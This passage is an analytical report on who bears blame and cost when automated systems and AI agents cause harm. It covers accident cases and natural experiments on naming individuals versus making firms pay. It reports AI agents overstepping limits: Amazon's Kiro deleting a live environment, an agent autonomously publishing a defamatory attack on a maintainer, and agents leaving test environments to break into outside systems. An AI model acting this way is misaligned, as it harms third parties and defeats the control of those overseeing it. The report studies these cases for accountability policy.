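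*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents, so delegation does not always make people behave worse. In a collective risk dilemma, group members pay into a common fund and risk losing the money they kept if the fund falls short. The result may differ from the die-roll result because people who cheat on a die roll lose nothing, whereas a player who contributes too little may share the loss. If so, what deployers stand to lose may matter more than whether they use a machine.

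A direct test of a naming rule would need different participants to play the deployer and the named human. The deployer would decide how much to spend on preventing accidents and keep whatever was left. The named human would be able to stop a dangerous deployment in some groups but not in others, and the victims would decide whom to punish. Researchers could see whether the deployer spent more once the rule applied, before any accident happened. None of the experiments described here has this design, and even one that did would leave out the lawyers, insurers and layers of management that affect how a real company responds.

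## Accidents with automated systems: who was punished and what the deployer changed

Unlike experiments, accident cases can show what a real company did after an automated system caused harm. The useful facts about each accident are who could have prevented the harm, whom a court or employer punished, what the deployer paid and what it then changed. The idea of the moral crumple zone comes from two famous accidents, but it covers only whom the public blamed.

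### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares what investigators learned about each accident with what officials and journalists emphasised. The first was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Other valves, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

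The plant's managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points out that "human error" in such accounts usually means the operator's error, not the designer's or the manager's.

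The second accident was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and sounded again whenever a pilot made the right correction. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The official report described a combination of causes, but American coverage focused on the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

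Elish thinks aviation rules help direct blame towards pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when the handover itself causes a crash, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. This rule has existed for decades, and it holds a named human responsible, as the rules now proposed for AI agents would. Elish acknowledges that flying became much safer in that time, but she credits automation rather than the rule.

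Elish's reading of inquiries and press coverage can establish that people blamed operators more than the evidence warranted, but not how often this happens, because she chose well-known accidents and quoted particular articles rather than using a representative sample. She also writes that her subject is cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

Her two accidents fit the scapegoating prediction less well when it comes to legal and financial consequences. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, part of which the plant's owner paid, and regulators required better control rooms and training across the industry. The press put much of the blame for the Air France crash on the pilots, but the airline replaced the faulty type of sensor on its A330s within weeks, and both Air France and Airbus later stood trial for manslaughter.

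### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

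Uber could have prevented the death too. Its software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever that software was driving. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking away. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes, and attributed both to the company's inadequate safety culture.

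The order of events shows how little the driver's punishment can have influenced the company.

| Date | The driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Tempe's police chief says she might face charges | Stops testing and settles with members of the victim's family |
| May 2018 | | Closes its Arizona test operation |
| December 2018 | | Resumes limited tests in Pittsburgh with two people in each car |
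| March 2019 | | A county prosecutor finds no basis for criminal charges against the company |
| September 2020 | Pleads not guilty to negligent homicide | |
| December 2020 | | Agrees to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival |
| July 2023 | Pleads guilty to endangerment and receives three years' supervised probation | |

Uber made its main changes at least twenty months before the driver appeared in court, and it had left the self-driving business by the time she pleaded guilty. It added a second person to the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB welcomed these measures as a first step toward fixing the problems it had found. In 2018, Uber still faced possible charges, a suspension of its Arizona tests by the state's governor, and heavy press coverage. Any of these could have prompted the changes.

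Tempe therefore partly fits both predictions. The only person convicted was the employee closest to the machine, as the scapegoating prediction implies, although she had neglected a duty she could have performed. The company paid an undisclosed settlement, lost nine months of road testing, and took more care afterwards. The prosecution may have made safety drivers at other companies more attentive, but there is no good evidence on this. Beckers and colleagues point out that people cannot supervise a machine attentively for long, so any such effect would probably be small.

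Google had already drawn that conclusion without a fatal accident. Elish reports that the company redirected its self-driving programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in difficult situations. Its engineers expected the human backup to fail, so it changed the design.

### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

The driver in Tempe worked for the company, but the driver in the Benavides case was a customer, so the dispute was between the maker of an automated system and its user. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

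McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

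With punitive damages, Tesla's total bill was about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. By Shavell's formula, which raises damages to make up for accidents that go unpunished, that multiple would be right if Tesla had to pay for between one in six and one in five such crashes. Juries award punitive damages for bad conduct rather than for the difficulty of catching defendants, and this jury wasn't applying the formula. But compensation alone would deter a manufacturer very little if most drivers in McGee's position accept all the blame and their victims never sue the manufacturer.

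Tesla may still pay much less. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

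It is too early to credit the verdict with a change in Tesla's behaviour. The most relevant change came earlier, in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers after a federal safety investigation. The Chamber of Commerce does expect verdicts like this one to influence design, since it objects in its brief that the ruling would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

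Tesla is like a company that sells agents, and McGee is like the furniture retailer that uses one. The verdict suggests that an inattentive user can bear most of the responsibility, but that the maker still bears some.

### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*, whose report GeekWire summarises, that the agent's solution to a problem was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. A senior AWS employee called the company's outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

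Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool could have caused it. This explanation has some merit, since an agent with narrower permissions could not have deleted the system, but permissions are also one of the main precautions a deployer controls. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as an operator and that no second person had to review their changes.

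Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user rather than the agent. This matches Elish's description of a crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Yet Amazon did not publicly name or punish the user. It introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which means it treated the error as a weakness in its own procedures.

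Amazon did this even though, by its own account, no customer had asked about the interruption. It was unlikely to be sued, and a rule requiring a named human would have added little pressure. Companies like PocketOS already have good reason to stop an agent from deleting their own systems, so cases where an agent harms strangers are a harder test of whether deployers take care.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping website in one week, and a dispute about approvals followed in March 2026. In one incident, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before managers met to discuss the outages. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI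 were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems.

News organisations differed on what that meant. Fortune (2026) covered a reported rule that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

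Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that AI was involved in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. These accounts may be compatible, because a rule covering every change to a critical system would not be specific to AI users.

A sign-off rule of this kind would do more than record who is responsible, because a senior engineer can refuse a proposed change. It works as a control only if the engineer has time to read the change. Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and every additional review takes time from the engineers who remain.

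### An agent without a known owner

Amazon's engineers and customers all knew whose agent it was, but in February 2026 Scott Shambaugh could not tell who was running an AI agent that had published a 1,100-word attack on his character. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, published the attack after Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected its code contribution.

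The operator came forward about six days later but remained anonymous. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and told it to manage its own reminders and write a blog. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

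Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His evidence for the first possibility includes the agent's activity record, described in an earlier post on The Shamblog. The agent was active continuously for 59 hours, acting at regular intervals day and night, and the attack appeared eight hours in. All three estimates depend partly on claims by someone whose identity nobody has confirmed.

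The operator could have prevented the harm under any of these explanations, most simply by requiring approval before the agent published anything about a named person. The operator did take precautions, but none of them protected the people the agent might write about. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made its activity harder to trace. The accident model predicts this behavior from someone who expects to bear their own losses but not anyone else's.

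Nobody punished the operator, who paid no compensation. After other users criticised the agent's behaviour, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The agent stopped only after the story spread widely and Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator was also deleting the virtual machine and server, which would remove evidence of how the agent worked.

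The case is good evidence for traceability. Shambaugh wanted rules that identify agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable. Tracing alone would have given him someone to complain to or sue. He would still have had to prove defamation, and the operator might have had little money. Traceability might also have made the operator read the blog more often.

For contrast, Shambaugh points to the technology site *Ars Technica*, whose article about the incident contained AI-generated quotations he never said. The site withdrew the article two days after publishing it, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Shambaugh regarded this as accountability working, because readers knew which publication to blame and could press it to do better. After he wrote that, *Ars Technica* fired the reporter, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* describes.

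Unlike the person in a typical crumple zone, the reporter chose the tools and could have checked the quotations against the source. But editors also approve articles, and firing the reporter does not by itself make them check quotations more carefully. The withdrawal and public correction were the useful results for Shambaugh, and to get them he only needed to know who the publisher was.

### When the company is known but nobody is named

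In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into outside systems. The companies were the obvious ones to hold accountable, and neither named an employee as responsible. If organisations changed only when a person was named, these cases should have led to little change.

OpenAI made large changes after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it describes how it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also introduced one review before staff can use a model and another before release. The pause temporarily reduced its activity level, while the new controls raised its care level.

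Official consequences have been slower. *The Next Web* reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the companies cannot be fined under the Act for these incidents, even though the incidents are fully traceable.

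The prospect of fines may have contributed to OpenAI's changes, but the company had other reasons too. An agent that can leave its test environment threatens the company's own secrets as well as other people's systems, and customers and governments watch such failures closely. OpenAI changed a great deal without naming anyone, but firms with less to lose might not do the same.

### Organisations that paid

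The clearest counterexample to the crumple zone in Elish's article is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician corrected an entry quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while displaying an error that implied it had not. Technicians then repeated the dose. The technicians had pressed the buttons, but the victims sued the manufacturer and the press reported a computer error. Under pressure from American regulators, the manufacturer later added hardware safeguards that did not depend on the software.

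Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients who felt pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong. Good logs could therefore protect a named human if investigators read them before the public settles on an explanation, but they could also hurt that person if they contain an alert nobody had time to read.

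In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about bereavement fares, the chatbot answered the customer without an employee involved. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline, which could have prevented the error, paid for it, and the tribunal did not need to identify the employee who had set up the chatbot.

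The award was too small to change an airline's spending on its own. Shortly after the ruling, *Ars Technica* reported that the chatbot no longer seemed to be available on the airline's website. The airline may have removed it because of the ruling, the embarrassing coverage or an unrelated plan to replace it. If the ruling was the cause, the airline responded by withdrawing the chatbot rather than operating it more carefully.

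If Air Canada had been required to name a responsible human, it might have blamed that manager for failing to check the chatbot's answers, just as it blamed the chatbot. The airline would still have had to pay under vicarious liability. But the manager could have lost their job over a system that somebody else bought, and the public might have remembered the case as one person's mistake.

### What accident reports leave out

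Case reports are a poor way to detect deterrence, because successful deterrence usually leaves nothing to report. If a named manager refuses to approve a dangerous agent, there is no accident to write about. When deterrence fails and an employee is punished, people remember the case. A collection of famous accidents will therefore contain a larger share of scapegoats than all deployments with a named human would.

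Chance also influences which cases become public. Outsiders learned the details of the Kiro outage because Amazon employees talked to a newspaper, and Amazon holds internal reviews of many incidents that outsiders never see. Shambaugh happened to understand AI agents, had time to investigate and wrote a popular series of posts. Someone with none of these advantages might have suffered the same attack without anyone else noticing.

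Changes made after an accident are hard to interpret, even when they are well documented. Suppose an online shop averages one serious outage a week. By chance alone, it will have four or more in about one week in fifty, and the week after will still average one. A new approval rule introduced after a week with four outages would therefore appear to have cut them by three quarters, even if it had no effect. Amazon's reported reset was also due to last only 90 days, so even a real improvement could have been temporary.

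Uber might have added a second person to each car even without the threat of prosecution, and OpenAI might have paused its training even if no regulator had been watching. To separate the effect of punishment from the other effects of an accident, researchers need to compare similar firms that faced different rules at the same time. They also need to count harm across all the firms' activity, including years when nothing went wrong.

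## Natural experiments on naming individuals and on making firms pay

Changes in the law sometimes provide the comparison that accident cases lack. Suppose one state made every furniture retailer name a human for each of its agents and a neighbouring state did not. If bad merges fell from 40 to 30 per thousand deployments in the first state and from 38 to 31 in the second, about seven of the first state's ten would probably have disappeared without the rule, and the rule prevented only three. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years.

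Some of the laws studied this way put a person's name on a decision, while others changed who pays for harm. The studies are about auditors, factories and oil wells, not AI agents.

### Auditors who sign their names

A listed company's accounts are audited by an outside accounting firm, led by an engagement partner who has a large say in how much checking the team does and whether the accounts deserve a clean opinion. Britain made these partners sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

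Researchers cannot watch auditors at work, so they look for signs of poor auditing in company accounts. A common measure is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and that the state of the business does not explain. Large discretionary accruals can mean that managers manipulated the figures and the auditor let them.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the signature requirement with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. The results generally pointed to better audits in Britain, and audit fees rose significantly. A later American study, *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, lists smaller abnormal accruals and fewer companies meeting an earnings threshold among the signs of improvement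 that Carcello and Li found. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts also had better information about British companies after the requirement, partly because the audits had improved.

The main doubt is about timing. The rule took effect for British companies at the same time, in the middle of a financial crisis, so the comparison companies had to be foreign. If the crisis affected British accounts differently from American or European ones, some of the apparent improvement may not be due to the signatures.

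The Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing, also introduced a signature rule. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues compared several measures of Dutch audit quality before and after the rule. They also compared Dutch companies with British ones, whose audit partners did not start signing at the same time. They detected no substantial change.

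### A name on a separate form

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed in 2009 that audit partners sign reports in their own names. Large accounting firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits and raise costs without improving audits. After six years of argument, the board compromised. Partners still sign only the firm's name, but the firm must name the partner on a separate form, which the board publishes on its website. The form is due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The rule covers reports issued from 31 January 2017.

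Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first months of the rule. Chan Li had also worked on the British study. They had data on between 2,203 and 3,226 American companies, depending on the measure, and used two main comparison groups. The first was large companies that had already identified their audit partner in annual-meeting material on their websites. If publicity makes partners more careful, these partners should have been careful already. The second was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect.

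| Measure | Same companies, before and after | Against companies that already named the partner | Against companies that reported just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | Fell | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Predicted risk of misstated accounts | Fell | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Probably wrong opinions on internal controls | Rose | No clear difference | No clear difference |
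| Audit fees | Rose | Rose about 4% more | No clear difference |

With comparison groups, most of the audit improvement suggested by the second column can no longer be credited to the rule. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared the first year with the year before and reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. Cunningham and colleagues used comparison groups to test nine measures of quality, and only one showed a clear effect: companies newly covered by the rule became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Using British companies as a third comparison group produced no clear effect on the measures available for them.

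A result of "no clear difference" can miss a real effect when the data are noisy, so the range of plausible effects matters. In Britain, discretionary accruals fell by 0.041 relative to foreign companies. In the American comparison with companies that already named the partner, the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. A fall even half as large as the British one is therefore unlikely.

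The study's main weakness is that it covers only one year. Companies take on average more than two years from the start of a misstated period to admit that their accounts were wrong, so Cunningham and colleagues had to use a predicted risk of misstatement rather than actual corrections. Publicity could also work slowly, as investors learn which partners' audits tend to go wrong.

### Why the same signature had different effects

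Where the name appears may matter. The PCAOB's first proposal relied on the psychological effect of "the act of signing itself", which disappeared when the name moved to a form. American partners may also have already had more to lose than British ones. They faced personal penalties from the PCAOB and lawsuits from investors, whereas Britain prohibits class actions (single lawsuits on behalf of a large group of victims). Listing people's names on a website may not make them work much harder if they already fear penalties and lawsuits.

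The Dutch result fits neither explanation well. Dutch partners sign the report, as British ones do, and Blay and colleagues describe the two countries' legal and accounting environments as similar. If a signature were enough wherever lawsuits are relatively rare, Dutch audits should have improved too. Perhaps something else improved British audits in 2009, or the Dutch study missed a modest effect. On present evidence, it would be unwise to expect much from a signature alone.

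The history of the American rule helps to explain its weak effect. Accounting firms worried much less about partners' legal liability once the board proposed naming partners on a separate form instead of in the audit report. Several also predicted that the form would not make partners feel more accountable, and the first-year results are consistent with that. Moving the name to a form made the rule easier to accept but probably also weakened it. A register listing a responsible human for each AI agent would resemble the American form more than the British signature, unless being listed also changed what that human or the deployer stood to lose.

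Higher fees are also ambiguous, because they could pay for useful checking or for procedures that mainly protect the partner. In a theoretical model by Carcello and Santore, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, partners whose names become public gather more evidence and report more conservatively than is best for everyone. In *Audit Partner Identification*, Deng, Kim and Ye model a different side effect, in which partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers, and offer it as one reason the empirical findings are so mixed.

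### Bank executives with written responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, requires much more than a signature. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It argued that no one is accountable unless responsibility rests with an individual.

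Under the regime, regulators approve people before they take the most senior jobs. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to fulfil them. The chief finance officer, for example, is responsible for the firm's financial resources, and the chief operations officer for its internal operations and technology. A larger group below them, the certified staff, have jobs in which they could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm, rather than the regulator, must certify every year that they are fit for those jobs.

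The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the results in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It surveyed 140 firms and some senior managers. About 95 per cent of the firms said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, and 94 per cent of the managers agreed that behaviour had changed for the better.

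These figures are weak evidence of deterrence, because managers who need the regulator's approval to keep working in banking have an obvious reason to tell it that its rules work. The survey covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 firms, which Reid criticizes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, but a well-chosen tenth would be enough if the answers were reliable. Everyone Reid interviewed about the regime wanted to remain anonymous, which is more worrying than the sample size.

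The PRA also had no comparison group. Few other countries had comparable experience, and the PRA drew its evidence from surveys, interviews, regulatory data and published reports. The regime's staggered start might have allowed a better test. Senior people at insurers were already under a similar regime before December 2018, when the full regime extended certification to the staff below them. Comparing insurers with banks around that date could show whether certifying those junior staff changed anything.

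The evaluation is more informative about pay, because there it drew on more than people's opinions of their own conduct. Firms were adjusting executives' pay after things went wrong, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made the adjustments larger or more frequent. Firms also made only limited use of formal notices to report misconduct to the regulator.

The number of enforcement cases cannot show whether the regime works, because a small number could mean either that managers behave well or that regulators rarely pursue them. The PRA calls the regime "supervisory-led rather than enforcement-led", and Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the regulator acknowledged that cases take a long time to bring. Supervisors use the written responsibilities mainly to work out whom to question about a new risk. This may encourage care without any fine, but it requires a regulator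 that keeps asking questions, and most deployers of AI agents do not have one.

Ten years after the regime began, the government decided to scale it back. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published on 22 April, sets out the final plan, following a consultation that drew 58 responses. The Treasury and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping senior managers accountable. The plan removes the certification of less senior staff from the statute and leaves regulators to design a lighter replacement. Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval.

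The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs the regime jointly with the PRA, made smaller changes under existing powers in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). Most of these took effect on 24 April. The larger changes need an act of Parliament, and Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May included a bill to make them.

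In the consultation, large firms described thousands of individual assessments every year under a naming rule that reached far down the organisation, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Many respondents had an interest in cheaper rules, and a minority argued that certification supports a culture of accountability among less senior staff. Even so, the government chose to keep executives accountable and loosen the rules for the people below them.

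### Chief executives who certify the accounts

The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave named executives an even stronger reason to care about accurate reporting. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. When the PCAOB proposed that audit partners sign their reports, it argued that signing would increase accountability much as these certifications do.

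The effect of certification is hard to isolate. The same act created the PCAOB and made companies report on their internal controls, so better accounts after 2002 could have come from any of these changes. The law also left no natural comparison group of similar American listed companies whose executives signed nothing. The PCAOB's analogy between executives and audit partners also leaves out a difference in power. A chief executive who is afraid to sign can hire more accountants or replace the finance director. An audit partner can demand more evidence or refuse a clean opinion, but cannot reorganise the client.

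### Officers and reviewers

All these laws name people with considerable authority, which should make naming more likely to change behaviour. Even so, the best-controlled study, on American auditors, found little change. These laws don't show what happens when the named person can neither change the work nor refuse to approve it.

If the furniture retailer were a bank, the regime would probably hold its chief operations officer responsible for the agent, because that job covers technology. The PRA has issued guidance on senior managers' responsibility for algorithmic trading, in which software buys and sells on a bank's behalf. An operations officer who feared the consequences of a bad merge could pay for full care. Someone employed only to click "approve" could read more carefully, if there were time, or stop approving merges and risk conflict with their boss.

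The duty to take reasonable steps also changes what investigators would ask after an accident. They would ask what the officer did about permissions, staffing and testing. If they had only a name on a form, they would be more likely to ask who approved the merge. The retailer could also write a statement of responsibilities for its customer-service manager, but somebody would then have to notice that the manager had no authority over the agent. This may be the most useful feature of the British regime for AI agents, although nobody has measured its effect separately.

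### When a court protected parent companies

The evidence on making firms pay comes largely from pollution. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners or operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Cleanup costs about $43 million on average for sites on the national priority list. If a subsidiary runs the site and cannot pay, its parent company normally loses only what the subsidiary was worth. Before 1998, appeal courts in some parts of the country also made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while courts elsewhere protected parents more strongly. That year the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so parents gained protection in the regions that had used them, and little changed in the others.

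Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that subsidiaries' plants in the affected regions increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to plants elsewhere. Superfund clean-ups mainly target this kind of waste. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. The main analysis compared plants in different regions that had the same parent, so a general change in a parent's attitude to pollution cannot explain the result.

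Akey and Appel then looked for the cause and found that affected plants cut back on process changes that reduce pollution, such as modified equipment, by 15 to 17 per cent. Output and employment did not clearly change. In the accident model's terms, the care level fell and the activity level stayed about the same. Akey and Appel think activity held steady because the costs of clean-up and prevention are often fixed, so they have little effect on whether a plant produces one more unit.

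Emissions rose mainly at subsidiaries in weak financial health, where the parent's protection from liability was most likely to matter. This fits the judgment-proof problem. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not have affected, showed no increase, as expected if the ruling caused the rise. Investors seem to have understood that the ruling could benefit parent companies, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by roughly 1 per cent more than expected around the Supreme Court hearing.

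There are some reasons for caution. Plants report their own emissions, although the Environmental Protection Agency audits them and can penalise false reports. The courts are grouped into only eleven regions, so an unrelated event in one could distort the comparison, but the increase remained when Akey and Appel left out each region in turn. Most entries in the data recorded no ground pollution, which makes percentage changes hard to calculate reliably, but the result was similar at plants that had already polluted the ground before the ruling.

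This study is unusually good at separating the effect of making firms pay from the effect of identifying them. A public database listed each plant's emissions by chemical and named its parent company both before and after 1998. The ruling reduced what some companies could expect to pay without making any company harder to identify, and the companies whose expected payments fell took less care.

### When Texas made oil producers post bonds

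Texas changed the law in the opposite direction. Oil and gas operators are supposed to plug their wells when they finish, but a small company can go out of business and leave the cost to the state. In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring operators to buy a bond, which is an outside financial firm's promise to pay if the operator does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the bond's price depended on an operator's finances and safety record, so a history of accidents immediately became expensive.

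Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effect by comparing the output of operators that already had a bond with that of operators that did not need one yet. The rule applied to each company when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Companies could not choose a late date because the state regulator had assigned the renewal months. A fifth of the operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year in 2010 dollars, far too little to pay for a serious accident.

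The first effect was that many small operators left the industry. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, gives the share of companies that left in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it took effect. It covers companies that had been producing since before 1997.

| Size of company | Year before | Year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
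| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Most of the departing companies' production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so total production did not collapse. The better wells were especially likely to change hands. Output fell by about 5 per cent among the smaller operators that stayed.

Companies also seem to have taken more care. Before the rule, companies that left the industry abandoned an average of about eight unplugged wells for every hundred leases (rights to drill on a piece of land) they had operated. Afterwards, they abandoned between two and three. The total fell more steeply, from about 16 wells a month to about three, partly because fewer companies were leaving by then. Violations of water-protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. The fall came from small drillers. Large drillers, which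 could already have paid for their damage, hardly changed, so they serve as a comparison group within Texas. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig, or by 51 per cent relative to neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change in the law.

The blowout figure is the least certain of these. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals, so it is unclear whether small operators caused the improvement. Boomhower also counts violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, about nine months before the first companies needed a bond. Some operators may have cleaned up early to get a better price on their bonds, but another change in the industry could also have contributed. Boomhower checked the regulator's other rule changes in those two years and found mostly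 procedural ones.

Some of the departures may reflect expensive cover rather than dangerous operators. According to the House Research Organization (2003), which analyses bills for the Texas House of Representatives, supporters of a bill to soften the law complained that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price. Until September 2004, operators could instead pay a fee of 12.5 per cent of the bond's value, according to an analysis by the Texas Legislature. Those who paid it had higher costs, but no insurer judged their safety record.

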